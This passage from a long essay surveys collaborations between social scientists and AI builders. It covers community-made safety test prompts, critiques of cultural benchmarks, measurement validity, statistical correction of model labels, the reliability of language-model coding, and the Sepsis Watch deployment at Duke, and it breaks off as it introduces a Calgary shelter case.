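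The lab withheld the posts and images, and reworded any post it quoted so that nobody could find it by searching. SAFELab now has an advisory board that includes violence prevention workers and young people who were formerly involved in gangs, and it states in its published rules that it does not "currently" share datasets with law enforcement. These rules protect the data better than they protect the method, because Zhong and colleagues published their code, and a police department with its own labelled posts could adapt it.

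The people who wrote the posts had no say. The social workers tried to ask for their consent, but nobody replied. SAFELab now thinks it is unreasonable to expect individual consent from people who are so hard to reach, and is looking at asking families or communities instead. That would be better than asking nobody, although a teenager might not want their family or community to decide for them.

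None of the five papers reports a trial of the classifier with outreach workers. SAFELab moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022. It has since broadened its work from violence and grief to joy and healing online, and built a website, Neighborhood Navigator, with the New York mayor's office. According to Penn Today's *Developing new interventions to combat youth violence* (2025), Patton still uses AI to study how young people talk about gun violence, but also how they talk about wellness.

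### Writing safety tests in Hindi

SAFELab's local experts interpreted other people's posts. In a project by Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds tools and datasets against online abuse, people with experience of such abuse wrote the data themselves. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) describe the project in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, an ethnography based on eight months with Tattle in 2024 and 12 interviews.

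MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, was building a benchmark to test whether language models respond safely to dangerous requests. It funded Tattle to produce 2,000 test prompts in Hindi on two hazards, hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle wanted to show that people who knew these harms in their own language would produce better prompts than translation from English would. It invited 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them.

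They met online for six 90-minute workshops, at most one a week. Small groups discussed reported crimes and common stereotypes, then wrote prompts in a shared document and built on one another's ideas. Some contributors were uncomfortable with shared documents and only talked, and others later turned what they said into prompts. Because the material was distressing, Tattle opened the documents only during the workshops and arranged access to counselling.

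The contributors could also challenge the categories. They objected to "sex-related crimes" and argued that the hazard should be sexual violence, which matters where some forms of sexual violence are not crimes. In a related project, contributors from feminist media organisations collected and annotated abusive words in Indian languages. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a job, and suggested adding "profession" as a label, which annotators limited to a fixed list cannot do.

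Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in the Indian industry. The usual rate is very low, and of the 16 online work platforms that Fairwork rated in 2025, only four paid at least the local minimum wage. At the end, Tattle shared out the money left in the budget for contributors, which added 932 rupees per workshop. If all 23 people had attended every session, their pay would have totalled about $4,200, or $2 a prompt, not counting staff time and counselling.

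Tattle learned that its approach looked expensive to funders. MLCommons had accepted the proposal only as a pilot, and Tattle doubted that anyone would pay for a larger dataset made this way. Equal pay suited some contributors better than others. An assistant professor who had worked on an earlier dataset described the money as "like a gift or a prize", while a writer and policy consultant turned down the Hindi project because she expected higher pay.

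The hardest question was who should control the finished data. Tattle considered whether to let social media companies use its list of slurs for free, charge them and share the income with contributors, or refuse. It wanted the contributors to help decide, but most of them thought Tattle should decide. Several had more urgent worries. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence, and one contributor asked why anyone was trying to solve online abuse at all. Only one contributor pressed for more independence and questioned the licence on the Hindi prompts.

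Chandhiramowuli helped Tattle define the hazards and plan the workshops, and Tattle commented on a draft of the paper, so this is partly an insider's account of one organisation. Its candour about the failures makes it more convincing. But it examines how people made the prompts, not the prompts themselves. It doesn't show whether they catch dangerous answers that translated prompts would miss, which a sceptical funder would want to know.

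### Benchmarks that test for "culture"

Most benchmarks of what language models know about different cultures involve much less contact with the people concerned. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) set out to examine 20 of them, though their table lists 21. They found that most treat culture either as a set of facts, such as which foods people eat at a festival, or as a set of opinions that a survey can measure. Anthropologists usually see it as something people do and argue about, and which changes with the situation. The critique identifies six faults:

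| Fault | Example | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| The data come from websites with mostly Western, urban users | Social Chemistry 101 draws on Reddit | Nearly all |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 16 |
| Survey answers replace moral reasoning | MoralBench turns ethics into scores | 7 |
| Countries stand for cultures | LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture" | 6 |
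| The majority's answer counts as correct | Social Chemistry 101 collects varied reasons but trains models on the commonest answers | 6 |
| Questions lack context | CultureAtlas reduces culture to trivia | 4 |

The counts are only a rough guide. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and left out several datasets that already partly addressed these problems. Their text and table also disagree in places. For example, in the text they criticise two benchmarks, BBQ and CASA, for ignoring context, but in the table they mark both as free of that fault.

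Still, SAFELab's results suggest that some of the faults matter. If the lab had taken a majority vote, it would have discarded most of its examples of aggression, including many that only the local experts had recognised. SAFELab also relied on just two local experts at a time, so it could be criticised for treating a few annotators as representative of a whole group. Frey and colleagues acknowledge this and were considering focus groups.

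AlKhamissi and colleagues propose a pipeline in which social scientists help lead every phase, from defining the problem through data collection, benchmark design and annotation to evaluation. In the first phase, an anthropologist might ask whether "Indian culture" is a sensible thing to test. During annotation, the team would let people explain their answers and would record disputes as data. The proposal is based on early prototypes, and nobody has compared a benchmark built this way with an ordinary one.

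An anthropologist also can't replace someone who knows the setting. SAFELab's students had a background in social work and youth work but still missed the gestures. The social workers helped most by finding local experts through an organisation that people trusted and asking them questions that brought out what they knew. AlKhamissi and colleagues allow for local expertise by recommending that communities help design the scenarios and decide which disagreements matter.

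### Knowledge without power

All these projects face an objection that applies however good the labels are. A company or university that uses affected people's knowledge gets a better model, while those people get a small payment and no control over how anyone uses it. They may have helped build a tool that harms them. In Chicago, when a local expert explains what a hand sign means, anyone who later obtains the labels can learn it too.

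Frey and colleagues accept much of this. They write that involving local people must go beyond "harvesting" their expertise, and should extend to designing solutions and holding researchers to account. SAFELab paid its experts, consulted them about how to publish the research and later set up the advisory board. But Frey and colleagues admit that they had yet to involve the experts in every part of the work, and they thank the two young men without naming them as authors. (Being named might have been risky for people who had just left gangs.)

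Chandhiramowuli and colleagues go further and argue that a better dataset does not make up for past neglect, however well its contributors are paid. The people harmed also need a way to hold the companies to account, which Tattle could not provide. Some contributors took a more practical view. One thought it unfair that platforms might get the data for free, but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", because the platforms would never fix the problem on their own.

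In the Data Workers' Inquiry, academics in Berlin invite people who label data or moderate content for AI companies to investigate their own working conditions. Salim Wagner (2025), one of the organisers, describes in *Rethinking the Inquiry* how the workers chose their topics and formats, and asked for events with policymakers instead of academic articles. The academics had prepared 20 questions, but these were of little use. One worker pointed out that it made no sense to ask colleagues about their salaries when everybody earned roughly the same.

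This is the most thorough reply to the objection, but it had limits too. Nearly a third of the workers stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Salim Wagner acknowledges that the project could not directly change the workers' material conditions. Some workers were also frustrated that the academics kept leaving decisions to them, so the organisers began to offer more guidance.

Tattle's contributors had a similar reaction when asked about licences. Power over a dataset usually comes with meetings and paperwork, and people with demanding jobs may reasonably not want it. A right to refuse some uses of the data might suit them better than a duty to govern it. Before anyone writes a label, a project could agree which uses are off limits and let contributors withdraw their work if someone proposes a new one. Some communities have already written licences, such as the Kaitiakitanga License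 for Māori data, to deter companies from taking their language data without giving anything back. A licence can't stop a company or police force that ignores it, but it would give contributors grounds to object.

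## Validating and calibrating measurements of social concepts

A team that has agreed on its labels still has to show that they measure what it cares about. This is usually a construct, a concept such as harm or fairness that researchers cannot observe directly and have to measure through signs. Social scientists have measured disputed constructs, such as democracy and media bias, for more than fifty years. Computer scientists seldom learn the theory behind such measurement, although much of their work on fairness depends on it.

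### From a concept to a score

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms critics find in AI systems come from a gap between a construct and the measure used for it. For example, some US health systems use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The construct is need for care, but the models predict the cost of care because costs are on record. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were black. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. An engineer who tested only how well the model predicted costs would have found nothing wrong. COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, has a similar gap because it counts an arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes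 that never led to an arrest.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier that has four levels, and their main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The definition narrows this down. The team chooses some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then searches fields like sociolinguistics for signs that a reader can observe, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease, and decides how to combine them.
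3. The instrument is whatever finds the signs, such as annotators with guidelines or a classifier, together with a scoring rule.
4. The score is the result. If the rule is to add up the signs, a reply that likens women to cattle and older workers to worn-out machinery scores 2.

Machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to measuring it, without first defining it precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, offer only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

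A written definition lets a team separate objections to the definition from objections to the software that applies it. Somebody with a disability may object, without reading any code, that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". If the software counts the word "pig" in a recipe as an insult, the team should fix the software and can leave the definition as it is. Jacobs and Wallach treat the COMPAS dispute as an argument about definitions, which the mathematics made harder for defendants to join.

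In practice the levels are harder to separate. Wallach and colleagues accept that teams often have to revise their definition because of cost and feasibility. The Bristol data scientists' rule that "half true" counts as misinformation was both a definition and a labelling instruction. Both papers also rely on examples whose faults were mostly already known, and neither tests whether teams that follow the framework catch more problems than teams that don't.

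### Testing the score

A score should first be reliable, meaning that measuring the same thing twice gives similar results. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A system that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also ask whether it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, and Wallach and colleagues apply them to demeaning text:

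| Kind of validity | Question | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list of signs has no common slurs |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Disabled people say that "inspirational" is missing |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with validated measures of the same thing? | A classifier trained to find the same signs gives very different counts |
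| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other things? | The score is almost identical to a score for general hostility |
| Predictive | Does the score predict related facts that are not part of it? | Scores are no higher when the user's prompt mentions one of the groups |
| Hypothesis | Does the score fit what researchers already know? | Demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, but high-scoring replies attract no more of them |
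| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | A filter blocks disabled people who want help writing about their own lives |

Developers usually test a model only against labelled data, and the labels may be wrong. Convergent validity can mislead in the same way. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, because they all share the same fault.

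Consequential validity matters because the consequences of using a measurement can expose a mistake in how the concept was defined, although misuse alone doesn't make a measurement wrong. If the filter blocks disabled people's accounts of their own lives, the team may have defined demeaning text so broadly that it includes descriptions of being demeaned.

Validity is a matter of degree, and how valid a measure needs to be depends on its use. A score that is good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot may not be good enough for deciding whose posts to delete.

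### Finding signs that nobody listed

A team that takes its signs of a concept from the literature can include only what other researchers have already noticed. In grounded theory, a long-established method in sociology, researchers instead build their categories from the texts as they read. Nelson (2017), in *Computational Grounded Theory*, adds software to this method in three steps. She applies it to about a million words published by four organisations in the US women's movement, one in Chicago and one in New York from each of the first two waves (which ended in 1920 and the early 1980s). Historians had mostly contrasted the two waves.

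In the first step, Nelson used software to look for patterns. She compared how often each organisation used each word, and used topic modelling to group related words. She had to choose the number of topics, and settled on 40. With 20, the model combined car maintenance with sexually transmitted infections, and with 50, it spread the classes at Hull House, the earlier Chicago organisation, over three topics. The distinctive Chicago words were mostly concrete, such as "hospital", "school" and "Nixon", while many of the New York ones were abstract, such as "history" and "oppression". She hadn't noticed this difference when she read the texts sentence by sentence.

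The second step is close reading. Nelson read the ten texts that the topic model ranked as most representative of each main topic. The Chicago groups provided services, such as public baths and pregnancy tests, and tried to get public institutions to take over those services. The New York groups started from individual women's experiences and drew general conclusions about society. She also noticed that the New York texts named more individuals and the Chicago texts more organisations.

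In the third step, she tested both patterns on all the texts. Using a dictionary in which people had rated almost 40,000 words for concreteness, she found that the New York texts were 6% more abstract than the Chicago ones. For comparison, the difference between a work by Kant and Wikipedia's page on Germany was 16%. Software that recognises names found 2,775 individuals and 1,799 organisations in the New York texts, compared with 3,421 individuals and 5,567 organisations in the Chicago texts.

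The last step protects against selective reading, but it is not an independent test. Nelson measured the same texts the patterns came from, so she could not find out whether other women's groups in the two cities differed in the same way. *Computational grounded theory revisited* objects more broadly to the assumptions that software finds natural clusters of meaning, that a researcher can understand texts after limited reading, and that indirect checks are enough. It proposes that the researcher lead and the computer assist.

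A team studying a chatbot could avoid the first problem, because a chatbot can always produce more text. Suppose the team compares replies about disabled people with other replies and finds that "inspiring" is unusually common in the replies about disabled people. The social scientist reads those replies and decides that many of them are patronising. The data scientist then generates a new set, and they check whether the same pattern appears.

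### When two coders disagree

The instrument is often a pair of people, and the usual check on them is how far they agree. In an invented example, two coders label 100 posts:

| | Second coder: harmful | Second coder: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: harmful | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| First coder: harmless | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, or 0.80, but some of that is luck. If each coder had handed out the same number of "harmful" labels at random, both would have chosen "harmful" for 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of the posts and "harmless" for 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875. Chance agreement is therefore 0.575. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

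kappa = (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. No single pass mark suits every task, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. For example, two coders might label 100 posts and agree that 2 are harmful and 92 are harmless. If each also labelled 3 posts harmful that the other labelled harmless, they would agree on 94% of posts but have a kappa of only 0.37.

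Kappa also doesn't show why the coders disagreed on the 20 posts in the table. To find out whether the disagreements are errors, the team can ask both coders to label the same posts again a few weeks later. A coder who often contradicts her own earlier labels is probably making slips or struggling with vague guidelines. If the labels are stable and the disagreements are mostly about one kind of post, the coders probably know different things or have different standards. The direction of the disagreements is another clue. The first coder was stricter in 15 of the 20 cases, and a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way.

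The team should then ask the coders for their reasons. If one did not recognise a slur, she can learn it and relabel the posts. But both may understand a joke about disabled people and still disagree about whether it is harmful. More training might push them towards the same answer and raise kappa, but it would hide that disagreement. The team could instead report both rates, 35% and 25%, or say whose judgement the score represents.

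High agreement between annotators can also be misleading. SAFELab's two students both missed most of the aggression that the local experts saw, so a high kappa between the students would not have meant that their labels were accurate.

### Correcting a model's count

When a collection is too large for experts to read in full, a team may use a model to label it and have experts check part of it. Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 10,000 posts as harmful, or 30%. Experts read a random sample of 500 and find that the model wrongly flagged 50 and missed 20. In the sample, the model overcounted by 30 posts, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 24%.

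To work out the margin of error, the team scores each wrong flag as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct label as 0. These scores have an average of 0.06 and a variance of 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06² = 0.1364. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.1364 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 points either way. If the experts had found the same 24% in their sample and the team had ignored the model, the margin would have been 3.7 points. The model has therefore saved the experts from reading about 170 more posts, which is useful but not dramatic.

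If researchers simply replace the model's labels with the experts' for those 500 posts and keep the model's labels for the other 9,500, they get 29.7%, because nearly all of the model's mistakes remain.

The worked example is the simplest case of *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), a method that uses an expert-labelled sample to estimate how far a model's errors shift a result, and then corrects for it. The method also works for other statistics, such as regression coefficients. In a related method, design-based supervised learning, experts may read a larger share of some kinds of post than of others, as long as the team sets the sampling probabilities itself. Free software exists for both methods, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) says teams should consider keeping the model's probability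 for each label, not just its top choice, because this can affect how precise the corrected result is.

A correct total can still hide a serious error. Suppose half of the 500 posts came from each of two communities:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts read | 250 | 250 |
| Flagged by the model | 100 (40%) | 50 (20%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmful, according to the experts | 60 (24%) | 60 (24%) |

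The totals are the same as before, but if the team subtracts 6 points from each group's rate, it will report 34% for group A and 14% for group B, even though the experts found no difference between them. The team has to correct each group separately, and with only 250 posts in each, the margins of error grow to about 5 points for A and 3.5 for B. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on how online conversations develop. Language models' errors distorted some findings, depending on where in a conversation the errors occurred. Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the distortion, and correcting for the models' overall error rates didn't remove it.

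These methods also assume that the experts are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes that assumption. A model labels every post, ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert reviews part of that sample. The expert mostly reviews posts the coders disagree on, but also some they agree on, which can reveal mistakes the coders share. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's. In tests, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the coders' labels were informative.

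Even then, as Chew and Williams acknowledge, the "true" label is only the one the expert would have chosen under the team's procedure. If the definition of harm is wrong, the statistical estimate will be precise but will measure the wrong thing.

### How well language models code

Researchers used to train a separate classifier for each labelling task. Now they can give a language model a codebook (a list of categories with definitions) and ask it to label any number of texts. This works well for some tasks and poorly for others. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4o applied a human-written codebook to medical education transcripts with an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 had to invent the categories, 31% matched the human ones. The researchers considered another 26% reasonable and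 42% not. Than, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested four generative models against hand coding and found that the models' success varied considerably between categories.

Those models are now old. Marston and colleagues tested 46 models on 150 invented interviews in which refugees described needs that aid had not met. Several matched experienced human coders. But the models varied in how well they recognised needs expressed indirectly, and concerns such as discrimination and physical safety, which are the most important for an aid organisation to catch. Real interviews may also be harder to code, because a language model wrote the test interviews from the researchers' outlines. The study comes from KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding on its own platform.

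Most such studies take human coding as the standard. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, questioned this by judging people and models the same way. Three trained researchers and five language models applied a codebook of 72 categories to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. Because a message could have several codes, Liu and colleagues measured agreement as the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people but 0.30 between people and models.

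By the usual standard, the models did badly. But an education researcher who had not taken part in the coding compared 855 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had produced them. When the researcher preferred one answer in a human–model pair, it was the human's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, which is no real difference. In several categories, the researcher preferred the models' reading to one the human coders had agreed on. The coders had spent three rounds aligning their understanding of the codebook, which may have taught them the same habits. However, one expert's judgment is weak evidence for ranking humans and models, and two of the authors work for a company, Colleague AI. The models also relied on definitions that the human coders had written.

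Accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. GPT-4o, which did best, found a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none, and missed or reversed 36% of the real differences. On one task, some labels with an F1-score of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

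Models can also err consistently in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a lenient model can make an online platform look safer than it is. Because different models err in different directions, a researcher who switches models halfway through a project may reverse the finding without noticing.

A dishonest researcher could produce false findings on purpose. By choosing among the 18 models and a few wordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could get a statistically significant result for 94% of the comparisons where no real difference existed. With only the seven best models, they could still do so for about 70%. They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

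They also tested remedies, with less encouraging results than in the worked example above. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. The correction methods also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

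Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so the error rates are probably lower now. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human annotators disagreed on, so their tests left out much of what makes harm or fairness hard to measure. They also found that how much humans agreed on a task did not predict whether a model's labels would lead to sound conclusions.

A team also can't safely use a second model to check the first, because different language models often make the same mistakes (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, 2026). This matters particularly in AI ethics because developers often use one model to judge another's output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges. If the judge and the chatbot both treat "inspirational" as a compliment, the score for demeaning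 text will be low, and the team won't know that a shared mistake caused it.

### Researchers who refuse to use them

Better scores would not persuade the strongest opponents of using generative AI in qualitative research. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) presents the position of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They defend approaches such as reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers develop themes through repeated reading and treat their own subjectivity as a resource. Glessmer (2026) lists their three reasons in a blog post: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should be done by people, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content.

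These researchers consider kappa irrelevant. Another post by Glessmer quotes the view that coding can never be "accurate", because meaning is not fixed in the data. If that is right, perfect agreement with a human coder does not show that a model, or a second human coder, can do the work. The researchers care instead that a particular person has thought about the material and can explain how their own position affected their reading of it.

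Several replies accept part of this but reject a ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Positions* that refusing the technology entirely would stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative research. Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led analysis assisted by AI. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* is much less sympathetic, as its title suggests.

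*Scaling hermeneutics* (2025) illustrates a possible middle position. It treats coding as interpretation that can change the research question, but still explains how to do it with language models. The researcher rewrites each definition so that a model can follow it, and prompts it to generate reasons before a label. With GPT-4, this produced a kappa of at least 0.60 for eight of nine categories.

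Greenhalgh's distinction seems the most useful for a joint project, which usually involves both kinds of work. Someone has to decide what makes a reply demeaning, and the letter gives good reasons for a person to do that, preferably one who can be questioned about it. Counting these replies is different because it needs a fixed definition, which reflexive researchers don't claim to provide, and a team can check a model's count against a sample that people have read. The letter's third reason applies to both tasks, however. A team that refuses to use language models out of concern for the workers who filter toxic content would have to pay people to do the counting as well.

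## What the collaborations changed in tools

Measuring a harm accurately helps the people harmed only if someone changes a tool because of it. Members of joint projects report changes ranging from a page of documentation to a doubling in how often patients got the right treatment on time. Some of these changes are much easier to verify than others, and it is usually harder to show that the collaboration caused a change than to verify that the change happened.

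### Kinds of change and the evidence they need

| What changes | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A hospital gives nurses a sheet of warnings about a model | The sheet, and signs that nurses read it and act on it |
| Data | A team relabels posts after local experts explain them | Both sets of labels, checked against independent evidence |
| Model | Engineers retrain a classifier | Both models' results on the same new cases |
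| Interface | Staff see a client's whole history on one page | Both designs, and the decisions people make with each |
| Rules of use | A laboratory refuses to give its data to the police | The written rule, and records of whether people kept to it |
| A decision not to build | A team drops a planned risk score | A plan from before the decision, and notes on why the team dropped it |
| Outcomes for people | Fewer patients die | Results for similar people with and without the tool, preferably assigned at random |

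Changes to documentation, data and models are the easiest to show. Anyone can confirm that the Bristol data scientists released their code, and the computer scientists who worked with SAFELab could test their classifier with and without the experts' marks. A decision not to build something is the hardest to show, because it leaves no product to examine and often no paper.

One conversation can also lead to several of these changes. In ordinary software, designers specify the interface and engineers build the system behind it. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* and argue that this division fails for AI. If an app turns emails into a to-do list, for example, users' ideas about what counts as a task have to shape the training data as well as the interface. Designers and engineers coped by showing each other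 rough, low-level details that they would normally keep to themselves. This probably improves the tools, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards whose idea a change was.

Members' recollections are the weakest evidence that a collaboration changed a tool. Dated plans and versions are better because they show what the team intended before a colleague objected. An experiment on the finished tool can show that it works, but not whether the team would have built the same tool without its social scientist. Testing that would require giving similar teams the same task and including a social scientist in only some of them.

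### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection and the leading cause of death among patients in US hospitals. Doctors don't agree on a single definition, so a model has no settled ground truth to learn from. In 2016 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began work on Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that helps emergency staff find and treat sepsis early. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the project. The people who built the tool wrote the paper with Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, who had separate funding to study how staff used it.

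Clinicians shaped the tool's design before anybody trained a model. An earlier alert had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. The clinicians thought most failures happened after detection, when staff missed later treatment steps. The team therefore designed most of the tool's functions to track treatment, and put a nurse between the model and the doctors.

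Every hour, the model estimates how likely each patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, who is usually in another part of the building, watches the results on a tablet. Patients with a risk above 60% appear in red. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about them, and the doctor decides whether to treat. At this threshold, the model is correct for one in five of the patients it flags.

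The data scientists made no special effort to explain the sepsis model, although many experts consider explanations essential for trust. Sepsis is treated in much the same way whatever its cause, and the clinical leaders preferred accuracy to explanations. The team instead offered other safeguards, including a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that clinicians helped to design. The sheet, based partly on medicine labels, contains the model's test results and a warning to staff not to rely on the model for a diagnosis. The team also set targets in advance and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.

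Elish carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. She found that nurses had added a step that the designers had not planned. Before phoning a doctor, they read through the patient's full record so that they could answer questions.

In a separate study by Duke researchers, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors and found more of this work. Nurses saved up calls about patients in the same area, avoided phoning just before a shift change, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. One recalled that doctors had at first wondered whether the calls were related to a lawsuit. Doctors also asked why the model had flagged a patient, but the nurses couldn't tell them.

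*Repairing Innovation* (2020), a Data & Society report by Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how the tool disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors. The nurses had to mend them, partly through emotional labour such as working out how to present a score to a doctor. A test of the model's accuracy would not have measured this work, which Elish and Watkins call "repair". They argue that people who celebrate AI often overlook and undervalue it.

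Some nurses took extra care by waiting for more information to appear in a patient's record before they phoned, which used up part of the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

After the launch in November 2018, the team mostly changed the interface and the rules of use. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) list many of the changes in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. At first, the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who was expected to pass on treatment reminders. The team later had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. Early social research on the project had found that front-line staff cared about individual cases, whereas the team used statistics with managers. The team therefore prepared reports on single patients for the doctors and nurses who had treated them. Sandhu and colleagues add that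 nurses no longer had to phone a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

To respect doctors' authority over their patients, the team also decided to call Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never to use the term "artificial intelligence" when presenting it. But this can't have helped staff understand what they were using, and both nurses and doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they didn't know enough about machine learning to judge the model.

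The source of even a small change can be hard to identify. Nurses had been keeping notes on a paper form, and in January 2019 the team raised the limit on comments in the app from 80 characters to 200. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues attribute this change to user feedback. Sandhu and colleagues list more space for comments among the improvements that came from their interviews, held between January and April. Unless the team raised the limit twice, the interviews probably supported a change that was already under way.

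### Whether patients benefited

The strongest claim about patients comes from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account by one of the pilot's leaders. Hospitals are supposed to complete a set of tests and treatments within three hours of detecting sepsis. During the six-month pilot, Duke did this twice as often as it had on average over the previous two years.

The reported doubling can't use the same measure as the baseline in the 2020 paper. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues counted 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in roughly the six months before the launch, and found that 51% had received antibiotics and two tests on time. Doubling that would exceed 100%. The doubling comes from federal data, which relies on a sample of patients' charts and follows its own rules, so both figures may be right. But they give very different pictures of how bad things were before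 Sepsis Watch.

The team registered a trial in advance that compares patients before and after the launch. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 participants. The team had considered assigning patients at random, but only a small group of nurses had been trained, and what they learned from the tool could have affected how they handled patients in the comparison group.

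*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, warns that before-and-after results cannot separate an algorithm's effect from that of other changes. Much else changed at Duke, where staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project and the rapid response nurses had extra training on sepsis. One doctor described becoming more vigilant because it felt as if the Sepsis Watch nurses were looking on from upstairs. A less accurate model might have done nearly as well if a nurse had still phoned about the patients it flagged.

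Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the phone call matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers a similar system in two emergency departments. After the departments introduced the system, the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5 percentage points, and the rate of in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling a doctor or other clinician of their concern in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This was another before-and-after study, and nurses may have been quicker to speak up about patients who were obviously ill.

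If the nurses' work does explain much of the benefit, other hospitals can't get it just by installing the model. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the Sepsis Watch model on patients from another health system's emergency departments. Such a test can show whether the predictions remain accurate at other hospitals, but it doesn't cover what Duke's nurses had learned about phoning a busy doctor.

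### A shelter in Calgary

Fieldwork at the Calgary Drop-In Centre, a Canadian homeless shelter where about 500 people sleep each night, changed the design of an interface and led the researchers to leave something out. Staff can bar clients who endanger others. A bar may last a day, several months or indefinitely, and Calgary's winters are dangerously cold. Every week a committee reviews the most serious new bars, usually for 20 to 40 clients, and decides whether to keep, change or lift each one.

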